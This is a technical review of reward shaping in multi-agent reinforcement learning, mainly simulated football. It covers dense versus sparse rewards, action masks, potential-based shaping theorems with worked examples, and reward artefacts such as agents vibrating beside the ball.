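Killing an enemy carries a reward of −0.6, but it also brings a lot of gold and experience, so the penalty only slightly reduces the total reward. The health reward is nonlinear. A hero loses about 0.56 in reward when it falls from full to half health and about 1.44 when it falls from half health to none, so the reward discourages further damage more strongly when the hero is already badly hurt.

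Two adjustments apply to the rewards in the table. Each hero's reward has the enemy team's average reward subtracted from it, which keeps the game zero-sum. Every reward except the one for winning also shrinks during the match, to 60% of its previous value every ten minutes. Thirty minutes in, a barracks is worth 6 × 0.6³ ≈ 1.3, while a win is still worth 5. Without this decay, heroes would earn most of their reward late in the match, when they are most powerful, and the learner would neglect the opening. A separate setting, called team spirit, controls how much heroes share their rewards.

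Berner and colleagues then ran a small-scale experiment in which reward depended only on winning or losing. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which a random player scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of the time. The win-only team reached 155 and, to the researchers' surprise, consistently beat a hand-written program rated 100. But the team needed far more experience than the one trained with shaped rewards. After watching its matches, the researchers judged that it played the opening less effectively and had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end.

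That pattern makes sense because late decisions are the easiest to connect with the result, which comes at the end of the match. The shaped rewards, however, give agents credit for gold and experience from the first minutes.

The two runs also used different discount factors, with an effective horizon of 180 seconds for the shaped run and one hour for the win-only run. A win 45 minutes away would count for about three ten-millionths (e⁻¹⁵) of its value with the shorter horizon, but counts for nearly half with the longer one. The win-only team could hardly have learned its opening without this change, but a longer horizon also makes each return noisier. That noise may explain some of the slow learning, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of removing the shaped rewards.

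Self-play probably helped the win-only team a lot, because every completed Dota 2 match has a winner, however weak the teams are. In football, by contrast, two weak teams can play for a long time without scoring.

### Full teams that learned from goals alone

*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a goals-only reward was enough to win most matches against a strong opponent. In the early football results, that reward had looked hopeless against strong opponents, except perhaps for DQN. The study trained ten players at once, leaving only the goalkeeper to a script. The opponent was the built-in program at its maximum difficulty of 1.0, slightly harder than the 0.95 that Kurach and colleagues called hard.

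Computing power made a large difference. With 100 matches running in parallel and small batches, the team reached a 60% win rate after 12.7 hours but never reached 80%. When Song and colleagues doubled the batch size, the team reached 80% in 15.7 hours. With 250 parallel matches and batches five times the original size, it reached 80% in 4.9 hours.

The players also had help from an action mask, which ruled out pointless choices such as shooting when far from the opponents' penalty area. Each player received 217 numbers describing the match, including the positions of nearby players relative to itself. With the simulator's standard list of 115 numbers, which gives only absolute positions, the team did terribly even with the same kind of mask.

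Song and colleagues also found that learning was faster and more stable with a discount factor of γ = 1, meaning no discounting, than with 0.995 or 0.99. Without discounting, returns would normally be very noisy in a 3,000-step match, but the researchers split each match at the goals. The return for any action is therefore +1 if the team scores next, −1 if it concedes next and 0 if nobody scores again. Every action leading up to a goal gets full credit for it, including the tackle that won the ball a minute earlier.

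With γ = 0.995, one of the four training runs failed. Song and colleagues repeated that run with smaller penalties for conceding, and the team learned to win. It learned fastest with a penalty of 0.2 instead of 1. The reward was equally sparse in the repeated runs, so the failure can't have come from sparsity alone. In the earlier illustration of cautious play, an attack was worth 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03. With the 0.2 penalty, it's worth 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.05 = +0.01, so players facing the same bad odds no longer learn to stop attacking.

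This repair is based on one failed run, and Song and colleagues offer a second explanation: reckless attacking happened to work well against this opponent. Their winning teams relied on the scripted program's tendency to stray offside, and other teams could exploit them easily. A win rate against one fixed opponent is a narrow measure of skill. Kurach and colleagues had found the same thing when they trained one policy to beat another by almost 12 goals a match. The winning policy lost narrowly to the built-in program, which the losing policy had beaten by four goals.

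Song and colleagues did not train a matching team with dense reward, so we can't tell from their study how much time dense reward would have saved. The study does show that a team can beat the built-in program without it.

### Separating the reward from other help

Designers often add dense reward and action masks together, which makes it hard to tell which one improved the results. Qin and colleagues separated their effects in five attacking scenarios. Their dense reward was MaxEPV, the bonus for bringing the ball to more valuable parts of the pitch. The team receives any remaining bonus when it scores. In these scenarios the bonus could total at most 1.14, slightly more than the reward for a goal.

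The values of the areas came from professional football, so Qin and colleagues checked them in 510 matches between copies of a scripted team. Possessions that passed through the lowest-valued tenth of the pitch ended in a goal 1.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for the highest-valued tenth. The reward therefore favours areas where possession is more likely to lead to a goal, at least when this scripted team is playing.

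The action mask removes choices that are impossible or useless, such as a pass by a player without the ball. It also forces a player to shoot whenever the scripted team's conditions for shooting are met. The mask therefore contains expert knowledge about finishing, as the reward does about position.

In the simplest scenario, where one player faces an empty goal, most algorithms scored almost every time, with or without dense reward. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in a goal in the other four scenarios, which range from one attacker under pressure to a group facing a packed defence. Each number is the average of three training runs. MAPPO and IPPO are versions of PPO for several players, but only MAPPO uses a shared view of the whole match during training. QMIX learns the value of each player's actions and combines these values into one for the team.

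| Scenario | Algorithm | Neither | Dense reward only | Mask only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked Shot | IPPO | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| | MAPPO | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| | QMIX | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Support Option | IPPO | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| | MAPPO | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| | QMIX | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Passing Lane | IPPO | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
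| | MAPPO | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| | QMIX | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Compact Defense | IPPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| | MAPPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| | QMIX | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

All three algorithms failed in all three scenarios with several attackers when they had neither the dense reward nor the mask. The dense reward alone raised IPPO's scoring rate from zero to 83% in Support Option and 60% in Passing Lane. The mask alone did almost as well, at 68% and 53%, even though it left the reward sparse. In these two scenarios, the dense reward helped MAPPO but the mask alone did not.

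In Compact Defense, by contrast, the dense reward alone achieved nothing, and the mask alone appreciably helped only QMIX. With both, all three algorithms scored in roughly a third to a half of episodes. One likely reason is that the reward can bring the ball near the goal but doesn't indicate when to shoot, while the mask does. Qin and colleagues observed something similar in Blocked Shot, where QMIX without the mask sometimes kept dribbling until the goalkeeper could catch the ball.

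Some of these averages depend largely on chance. QMIX's 0.29 in Support Option comes from one run that scored 86% of the time and two that never scored. With three runs per setting, differences of a few percentage points mean little. A fourth algorithm, ParaDQN, chose low-level commands such as the power and angle of each kick. It stayed near zero in every scenario with several attackers, whatever help it received.

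In the full eleven-a-side matches, Qin and colleagues always used the reward and the mask together, so those runs provide no direct comparison. They do show that a dense reward can contribute very little. MaxEPV gives a reward only when the team improves on its best position in the entire match, which a weak team seldom does. In the final tests it supplied about 0.2% of the total size of the rewards for MAPPO and 0.3% for IPPO. Nearly all the rest came from conceding goals. In 150 matches each, MAPPO's teams scored twice and IPPO's three times.

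Dense reward can help defenders too. In *Embedding Contextual Information through Reward Shaping in Multi-Agent Learning*, Gu, De Silva and colleagues (2023) trained four defenders in Google Research Football against six scripted attackers. They kept the goalkeeper on its line so that its saves wouldn't hide the defenders' mistakes. They used VDN, a value-based method that adds up the players' individual values to get the team's value.

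Their extra reward estimates how dangerous the whole situation is:

danger = Σ (value of each area × probability that the attackers control it)

If an area near the goal has a value of 0.4 and the attackers have a 50% chance of controlling it, the area adds 0.2 to the danger. A defender who moves there and cuts that chance to 20% reduces the area's contribution to 0.08. The defender gets useful feedback even though the ball hasn't moved, which MaxEPV could not provide.

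After 2 million steps and five runs with each reward, the defenders with the extra reward did better against all three strengths of attack. Their average goal difference per episode was −0.15 versus −0.40 on hard, −0.12 versus −0.23 on medium and −0.07 versus −0.12 on easy. Gu and colleagues tested the final policies on only 32 new episodes, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Working out the danger at every step also made training slower in real time, which a comparison by number of steps doesn't show.

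### Why the gain varies so much

Dense reward has helped most where the learner would otherwise almost never succeed. With it, PPO went from drawing with the easy opponent to winning by almost nine goals, and IPPO in Support Option went from 0% to 83%. Where a learner rewarded only for goals was already scoring, the gain was small or absent, as with DQN against the easy opponent or IPPO in Blocked Shot.

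This may also be why the algorithm matters. DQN stores past experience and trains on samples from it, so it can learn from the same rare goal many times. PPO learns from a fresh batch of matches and soon discards it, so each rare goal is less useful. Kurach and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it can't be the full explanation, because reusing experience only helps once there is a success to learn from. QMIX also reuses old experience, and it still failed in most of Qin and colleagues' scenarios without help.

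Cooperative games show a similar effect. In Overcooked, a video game in which players cook and serve dishes together, *CooT* (2025) compared two methods that train agents with a varied population of partners. When trained with only the sparse reward, both methods did substantially worse in most kitchens and reached moderate scores only in the simplest layout, so the variety of partners did not make up for the missing dense reward.

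The gain from dense reward doesn't consistently grow or shrink as opponents get stronger. For PPO after 50 million steps, the checkpoint rewards improved the result by 8.6 goals against the easy opponent and 0.6 against the hard one. The defenders trained by Gu and colleagues instead gained most against the strongest attackers. The two tasks leave room for improvement against different opponents. A strong opponent stops an inexperienced attack whatever reward the attackers receive. Weak attackers miss many of their chances anyway, so better defending hardly changes the score.

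Dense reward may be unnecessary when the opponent is also learning. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), simulated drones raced one another in pairs. Those trained in competition on a sparse reward won 91.17% of their races on average, and they beat the dense-reward drones even on the obstacle-free tracks where the dense-reward drones flew best. Sparse reward gave no such advantage to drones that trained alone. Adding a competitive term to the dense reward didn't improve it and often led to more defeats, possibly because the two dense terms were hard to balance. A rival of similar ability gives a racer frequent wins and losses to learn from, much as self-play did in Dota 2. But these drones had no team-mates, so their training didn't involve dividing credit among a team.

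More computing power gives a sparse-reward team more chances to find its first successes, but it doesn't always let the team catch up with a dense-reward one. Between 20 million and 500 million steps, IMPALA rewarded only for goals improved by about five goals against the easy opponent, while the version with checkpoint rewards went from losing by one goal to winning by almost 13. Stopping both runs at 20 million steps would have made the checkpoints look harmful.

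The learner's inputs can matter almost as much as its reward. Kurach and colleagues trained IMPALA on several descriptions of the match, using the checkpoint reward against the easy opponent. After 500 million steps, it won by an average of 5.73 goals when given a list of 115 numbers and 12.89 when given a series of simple maps of the pitch. That gap is almost as large as the gap between the two rewards, so when a team fails to learn from goals alone, the reward may be only part of the cause.

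## When does shaping leave the best team behaviour unchanged?

Designers usually just add their dense reward to the goal reward. The policy that maximizes the total may then differ from the one that wins the most matches. Potential-based shaping can avoid this by rewarding a player for making progress and subtracting the same amount when the player loses that progress.

### Why the extra reward cancels out

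The designer first gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. In football, the potential might rise as the ball gets closer to the opponents' goal. When the game moves from state s to state s′, the player receives the usual reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the learner's own discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition never changes which policy is best for a single agent. A later proof, which Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov introduced in 2008, adds up the extra reward over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

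[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If the designer also sets the potential of the final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains:

return with shaping = return without shaping − Φ(s₀)

The player can't influence the starting state, so every policy loses the same amount. Suppose one policy earns 0.6 on average, another earns 0.4, and the starting potential is 0.5. With shaping they earn 0.1 and −0.1, so the first is still better by 0.2.

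The same holds from any point in the match. Q(s, a) is the return a player can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that shaping changes this value to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Passing, dribbling and shooting all lose the same Φ(s), so shaping doesn't change which of them is best.

This prevents a player from collecting reward by moving the ball back and forth. Suppose a player repeatedly carries the ball 10 metres forward and then 10 metres back. With a bonus of 0.01 per metre for forward movement only, the player receives 0.1 on the way out and nothing on the way back. After ten laps the player has received 1, as much as for a goal, although the ball is back where it started.

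Now let the potential be 0.01 for each metre beyond the starting point, with γ = 0.99, and treat each leg as a single step:

- Going forward pays 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099.
- Coming back pays 0.99 × 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, which counts as −0.099 because it comes one step later.

The lap pays exactly zero, and so does every further lap.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive factor, can make a worse policy look best in some task. A designer needs to know more about the task to rule this out.

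### The theorem for several agents

With several learners there is usually no single best policy to protect, because what is best for one depends on what the others do. The natural replacement is the set of Nash equilibria. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved a theorem about this set for any number of players, whether their interests agree, conflict or do both. Each player i may have its own potential Φᵢ, with a value of zero in every final state. The theorem has two parts:

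- **Sufficiency.** If every player's extra reward has the form γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s), the game with shaping has exactly the same Nash equilibria as the game without it.
- **Necessity.** If an extra reward does not have this form, there may be a game in which it changes the equilibria.

The first part follows from the single-agent result. Pick one player and hold everybody else's policy fixed. The player now faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so the sum telescopes as before, and for every policy πᵢ it might choose

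Uᵢ′(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φᵢ(s₀)

where Uᵢ is its expected return without shaping and Uᵢ′ its expected return with shaping. At an equilibrium, no alternative policy gives the player a higher Uᵢ. Subtracting the same number from every option can't change that, so the player has no reason to switch in the shaped game either. The argument works in both directions and for each player in turn.

Devlin and Kudenko published this argument in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011), while Lu and colleagues' article was still under review. The argument holds whether a designer shapes one player, one team or everybody, and the two teams can have potentials that favour opposite ends of the pitch. Devlin and Kudenko expect the same reasoning to cover players who see only part of the game. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field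 Games* (2021) extends the result to games with so many agents that each responds only to the distribution of the rest.

Potentials can also describe teamwork, since the state includes every player's position. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tested shaping in KeepAway, a simulated football exercise. One scheme encouraged players to keep a minimum distance from their team-mates, and another to take on specific roles.

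Lu and colleagues prove the necessity part by constructing a game with three states. In football terms, a player in midfield can finish a move directly or go to the wing first, and both routes end in the same state. Suppose the true reward is 0.05 for the direct route and 0 for the detour, and a designer adds 0.1 for reaching the wing. Ignoring discounting, the total reward is now 0.1 for the detour and still 0.05 for the direct route, so the player takes the worse one. A game like this can be built for any extra reward that is not a difference of potentials. If the extra reward favours one route by some amount, the proof sets the true reward to favour the other route by half that amount.

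This proves only that the bonus does harm in at least one game. If finishing directly were worth 1, a bonus of 0.1 for reaching the wing would not change the best team behaviour. A reward that fails the test may therefore be harmless in a particular game, but the designer has to check.

The guarantee also means that a potential can't remove an equilibrium the designer dislikes. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. If each player instead receives the sum of both payoffs, cooperating earns 6 rather than 5 against a cooperator, and 5 rather than 2 against a defector, so both players cooperate. But *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that this is a different game with a different answer. Potential-based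 shaping could not have produced mutual cooperation, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the original game.

### Which equilibrium the team reaches

Most team games have several equilibria, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the learners will find. In the stag hunt, the classic example, each of two hunters can safely catch a hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, and a hunter who tries alone gets less than a hare is worth.

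Devlin and Kudenko tested a game of this type with two Q-learning agents. The first agent chooses between a safe option, which pays 9, and a risky one. If it takes the risk, both agents must then pick the same one of two actions. They get 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. When the chance of matching is p, the risky option is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

The risky option is worth more than the safe option's 9 only if p, the probability that the two agents match, is above 0.95. Two beginners who choose at random match half the time, so the risky option is worth 0 to them. To learn it, they have to practise it while it still looks much worse than the safe one.

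Devlin and Kudenko then added potentials. A helpful potential function assigned 5 to the starting state, 10 to the risky state, 15 to the successful state and zero to all others. Since γ was 1, agents that took the risk and matched received an extra +5 at each of two steps. If the episode ends at zero potential, the last step adds −15, so the extra reward totals −5. The total is also −5 for the safe route and for a mismatch. An unhelpful potential function assigned the 15 to the mismatched state instead of the successful one, and the total is again −5 for all three routes.

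For comparison, another pair of agents received bonuses that were not potential-based, with 10 points for entering the risky state and 30 for mismatching. The table shows the total reward for each outcome with these bonuses, leaving out a 5-point bonus for the starting state that is common to every route. Devlin and Kudenko ran each experiment 100 times, for 100,000 episodes each time.

| Extra reward | Match | Safe option | Mismatch | What the agents learned |
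|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | −10 | To match, 72% of the time |
| Helpful potential | 5 | 4 | −15 | To match, 100% of the time |
| Unhelpful potential | 5 | 4 | −15 | The safe option, and never to match |
| Bonus that is not a potential | 20 | 9 | 30 | To mismatch |

The two potentials gave the same payoffs but led to opposite results. In both cases the agents ended at an equilibrium of the original game, as the theorem requires. Only the last bonus made failure an equilibrium.

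Shaping also made learning faster, whether the potential was helpful or not. With the unhelpful potential, the agents settled on the safe option after 10,000 episodes, whereas agents without shaping took 29,000 to settle. With the helpful potential, the agents were more likely to match after 2,000 episodes than the unshaped agents ever were.

A potential can change what agents learn without changing the payoffs because it acts like a change to their initial value estimates. Wiewiora proved this for single learners in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. A Q-learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping that starts with Φ(s) as its value estimate for each state s. Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to several learners. In their game, the helpful potential acts like a high initial estimate for the risky state, so the first agent goes there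 more often early on and the pair gets enough practice to match reliably.

A single Q-learner that explores enough will eventually correct a bad initial belief, so a poor potential only slows its learning. A team may not recover, because while one agent acts on its mistaken belief, the others learn to respond to what it does. By the time the first agent corrects its belief, they may all have settled into the worse equilibrium.

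Shaping just one agent can help the others. Devlin and Kudenko cite an experiment by Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a shaped agent led an unshaped one to a joint policy with a higher average reward. This is consistent with the single-round example, because repeating the game creates more equilibria.

Ng and colleagues suggested using the true value of each state under the best policy as its potential. Lu and colleagues show that this choice also works in games, where it lets a player judge an action by its immediate reward alone. In football, the potential would be something like the expected goal difference from the current position. But nobody knows these values before training, and a game with several equilibria can have several sets of them. A designer who gives the risky state a high potential is in effect assuming that the team will learn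 to coordinate there.

### Potentials that change, remember or advise

Some methods adjust the potential as training goes on. Researchers had assumed that a learner couldn't settle down until its potential did. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise. If the potential depends on time as well as state, the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times at which the player arrived in s and s′. The sum still telescopes, provided that the player pays back the potential each state had on arrival. Suppose a player enters a state with potential 2, and the designer raises that potential to 3 before the player leaves. Charging 2 on departure cancels the earlier payment. Charging 3 leaves the player 1 short, and the guarantee no longer holds.

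They tested this with potentials that kept changing. In a maze, a single agent received a new random potential between 0 and 50 at every step and still learned the shortest route of 41 steps, though more slowly than without shaping. In the coordination game, with the safe option now worth 5, each agent drew its own random potentials. Another version gave the mismatch the highest potentials, between 35 and 50, compared with 0 to 15 elsewhere. The agents never settled on mismatching.

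Surprisingly, both kinds of random potential helped agents learn to match, which they did in fewer than 10% of cases without shaping. That low baseline is odd, because with a safe option worth 5, the risk is worthwhile once the agents match 75% of the time, rather than 95%. But these runs lasted only 500 episodes, and the agents' deliberate exploration faded quickly. Random rewards may have helped by keeping the agents exploring for longer.

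The potential can also depend on which states the player has already visited. This matters for bonuses that a player can earn only once per match. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a proof for this case.

Potentials that depend on actions are less convenient. A designer might want to encourage passing itself, rather than any particular position on the pitch. Suppose passing and dribbling are both worth 0.5 without shaping, and the designer gives passing a potential of 0.2 and dribbling none. After training, the shaped values are 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for passing and 0.5 for dribbling. A player that picks the higher value will dribble, even though the designer wanted to encourage passing. The player has to add the potentials back before choosing to restore the guarantee that shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

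One later method was meant to convert any extra reward into a potential automatically. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues showed that this conversion can change the best policy. They proposed instead to reduce the extra reward to zero by the end of training. In a team, the players may already have settled into a different equilibrium by then, so removing the extra reward may not undo its effects.

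### Leftover potential at the end of a match

The cancellation depends on a final potential of zero. Otherwise the team keeps γᵀΦ(s_T), and its own play affects how large that is. Suppose the potential runs from 0 at a team's own goal to 1 at the opponents' goal, a match starts at 0.5, and γ is 1. Two teams play as follows:

- The cautious team holds the ball near the opponents' goal, at a potential of 0.9, until time runs out. It never scores.
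- The attacking team scores 30% of the time. Otherwise the match ends with the ball near its own goal, at 0.2.

On goals alone, the cautious team earns 0 and the attacking team earns 0.3. If each team keeps its final potential, the cautious team earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the attacking team earns 0.3 × (1 + 0.5) + 0.7 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.24, so the shaping reverses their order.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits the solution to Grześ, who in 2017 proposed treating the potential as zero on the last step. Both teams then lose exactly 0.5, so the attacking team is ahead again, at −0.2 against −0.5. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step normally subtracts the potential added by the step before, but no step follows the last one to subtract its potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping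 in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the designer has to set the final potential to zero explicitly when the learner works out the potentials itself.

With the final potential set to zero, every goalless match from the same starting position gives the same total return, however close the team came to scoring. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps the final potential to avoid this. Doing so gives a more lasting push towards the goal, but may change the best policy.

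How much potential-based shaping helps depends on the algorithm. Shaping lowers the return from state s by Φ(s). A policy-gradient learner learns from the difference between the return and its prediction of that return, so once the prediction has also fallen by Φ(s), the difference is the same as it was without shaping. Shaping therefore gives no lasting help to a learner that always waits for complete returns. PPO and IMPALA usually replace part of the return with their own predictions, so shaping can help them while those predictions are still poor.

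### Mismatched discount factors

Many designers leave out γ and simply pay the change in potential. This can be written as

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is proper shaping. The rest is a small reward for being in a state with a high potential. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.5, this reward is 0.005 per step. If the team held the ball there indefinitely, the discounted total would approach 0.5, or half the reward for a goal.

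Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, had this mismatch in a simulated factory where up to eight agents carried items between machines. Their shaping rewards were undiscounted differences in potential, while most of their learners used γ = 0.95. They acknowledge that this voids the guarantee, but they judged the practical effect negligible. Their evidence is a test in which both discounts were 1 and every episode ended at zero potential. However, that test also changed the number of agents and added emergency signals, so it does not isolate the effect of the mismatch. They also point out that no proof of optimality exists for deep Q-networks, with or without the mismatch.

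Liu and colleagues gave some of their teams a separate discount factor for each reward. Potential-based shaping could still leave the best team behaviour unchanged in this case, but each potential would have to use the discount factor of the reward it shapes.

### Do published football rewards pass the test?

None of the common football rewards below fully meets the definition, but some come much closer than others. The second column of the table ignores discounting.

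| Extra reward | Can a player earn it repeatedly by going back and forth? | Why it is not a true potential |
|---|---|---|
| Player's speed towards the ball, cut off at zero | Yes | No charge for moving away |
| Ball's speed towards the opponents' goal | No | No discount, no final payback |
| Reduction in the ball's distance from goal | No | No discount, no final payback |
| Bonus for a player's first touch | No, it pays once | No final payback |
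| CHECKPOINT | No, each region pays once | No final payback |

Liu and colleagues' reward for running towards the ball is the clearest example of shaping that fails to preserve the best team behaviour. With the illustrative weight of 0.001 from the opening section, a player that approaches the ball at 2 metres per second earns 0.002 per step. Covering 10 metres takes five seconds and earns 0.2. The player can then back away without losing any reward and start again. Four round trips take 40 seconds and earn 0.8, nearly as much as a goal.

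Removing the cut-off would stop this, but the reward would still not be potential-based, because it ignores the ball's movement. A player chasing a ball that rolls away at the same speed would earn 0.002 per step without getting any closer. Liu and colleagues limited the harm by letting training adjust the weight on this reward, whose relative importance fell quickly.

The reward for the ball's speed towards goal has no cut-off. Because the goal doesn't move, adding up this speed over time gives the reduction in the ball's distance from goal, so kicking the ball forward and back earns roughly nothing. Throw-ins may be a small exception, because the simulator moves the ball slightly towards the centre of the pitch and the ball's speed probably doesn't include that jump.

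In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024), teams receive 10 times the reduction in the ball's distance from the goal at each step, and 100 for scoring. The distance reward is a difference of potentials without the discount factor. Matches end after a goal or 500 steps, so a team that runs out of time keeps the reward for moving the ball closer to the goal. This could change the best policy, although the large reward for scoring makes that less likely.

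They also reward the player nearest the ball for approaching it, but only before they introduce opponents. To avoid penalising kicks, they switch this reward off while the ball is moving. This breaks the cancellation, because a player can knock the ball away without a penalty, wait for it to stop, and earn the reward for approaching it again.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space* (2015) combines several such terms for a single attacker. *Curious Exploration and Return-based Memory Restoration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) writes the reward out as

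r = (reduction in player's distance from ball) + 3 × (reduction in ball's distance from goal) + 1 for the first touch + 5 for a goal

The weight of 3 is there so that a good kick is rewarded. If the player kicks the ball 10 units straight towards the goal, the player is also 10 units further from the ball. With equal weights, the two terms would cancel and the reward would be zero. With a weight of 3 on the ball's progress towards the goal, the reward is 30 − 10 = 20.

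The bonus for the first touch would be potential-based if the player had to give it back. If the potential were 0 before the player touched the ball and 1 afterwards, then with γ = 1 the player would receive 1 at its first touch and lose 1 at the end of the episode. In the published version it keeps the 1, which is a fifth of the reward for a goal. The player therefore gains by going for a touch as long as this lowers the chance of scoring by less than 20 percentage points. This rarely matters for a lone attacker, which has to touch the ball to score, but it could matter in a team, where a player may be more useful waiting for a pass.

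CHECKPOINT, from Kurach and colleagues, avoids some of these problems by paying for each region only once and giving any team that scores the full bonus. But a team that doesn't score keeps what it has collected. Consider an episode that allows a single attack:

- One team always carries the ball through all ten regions and never scores. It earns 10 × 0.1 = 1.0.
- Another shoots from distance. It scores 40% of the time, earning 1 for the goal and 1 in bonuses, and otherwise collects nothing. It earns 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on average.

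The first team would earn 0 from goals alone, and the second 0.4. CHECKPOINT wrongly ranks the first team higher, and would rank it above any long-range team that scored less than half the time. If teams had to return their bonuses at the end of the episode, their totals would go back to 0 and 0.4. MaxEPV, the bonus that Qin and colleagues use, has the same weakness, because teams keep it even if they don't score.

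The problem disappears quickly as matches get longer, because the bonus can't exceed 1 however many attacks there are. With two attacks, the long-range team averages 0.8 goals and has a 64% chance of scoring at least once and earning the full bonus, for an average total of 1.44. The team that never scores still earns 1.0. CHECKPOINT is therefore much more likely to favour the wrong policy in short practice scenarios, where a team may get only one attack, than in a full match.

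## What unwanted habits does dense reward teach a team?

Dense reward can teach players habits that earn reward without helping the team win. Researchers call these habits artefacts of the reward. The term that rewards a habit is usually easy to identify, but proving that it caused the habit is much harder, because few experiments train the same team with and without that term.

### Touching the ball without playing it

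In 1999 Ng and colleagues reported the best-known example, a robot soccer player that learned to vibrate beside the ball. Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), explain that the added reward was for getting the ball. The player kept touching the ball and never tried to score. The slides give no reward values, so the numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose a goal pays 1 and ends the match, each touch pays 0.01, and the player can touch the ball on every second step of a 900-step match. Its return from vibrating is

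0.01 × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … + γ⁸⁹⁸) = 0.01 × (1 − γ⁹⁰⁰) / (1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.99 this comes to 0.50, so vibrating is worth more than a goal 69 or more steps away. With γ = 0.997 it comes to 1.56, so vibrating is worth more than even an immediate goal. A team needs a long horizon to learn from distant goals, but a long horizon also makes a small repeatable bonus more valuable.

Potential-based shaping prevents this by deducting reward whenever the player loses what it was rewarded for gaining. Andre and Teller (1999) used a different safeguard in *Evolving Team Darwin United*. They evolved a team for the 1998 RoboCup simulator contest by repeatedly mutating and recombining the best-scoring player programs. They scored each match on a list of achievements, ranging from getting near the ball and kicking it to scoring goals and winning, and weighted each item to outweigh all the lesser ones combined.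 A perfect mark for kicking was worth 0.01 and a single goal was worth 1, so no amount of kicking could make up for a missed goal.

That works because the kicking score has a maximum for the whole match. A limit on each step is weaker. For instance, *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) caps the reward for the ball's speed at 6.0 to keep a robot from earning more by hitting the ball excessively hard, but the robot can still collect up to 6.0 again on the next step.

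### Staying upright instead of competing

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained simulated bodies in one-against-one contests, including sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. Winning earned 1,000 points. A dense reward for basic movement gave humanoids 5 points per step for staying upright, so standing for 200 steps earned as much as winning.

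When Bansal and colleagues kept the dense reward throughout training, the sumo wrestlers learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring, which another term rewarded. The penalty defender learned to stand but not to defend. The kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it.

The kicker's reward explains its habit. At every step, the kicker lost one point per unit of distance between itself and the ball, and one per unit between the ball and the goal line. As with the lone attacker's reward in the previous section, the weights are equal, so a straight kick towards the goal adds as much to the first distance as it takes off the second. Carrying the ball shortens the second distance without lengthening the first.

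### Everyone runs to the ball

A reward for approaching the ball helps a lone player, who has to reach it anyway. In a team, every player can earn the reward at once, even if a team-mate already has the ball.

Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies*, used such a reward in a simple three-a-side game. Besides a large reward for goals, each player receives three dense terms:

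- **Approach:** θ_exp × (d · v), where d is the direction the player chooses and v is the vector from the player to the ball.
- **Ball progress:** θ_ball × (ball's velocity · vector from the ball to the opponents' goal), which every team-mate receives.
- **Spacing:** θ_dist × the player's average distance from its team-mates, up to a maximum.

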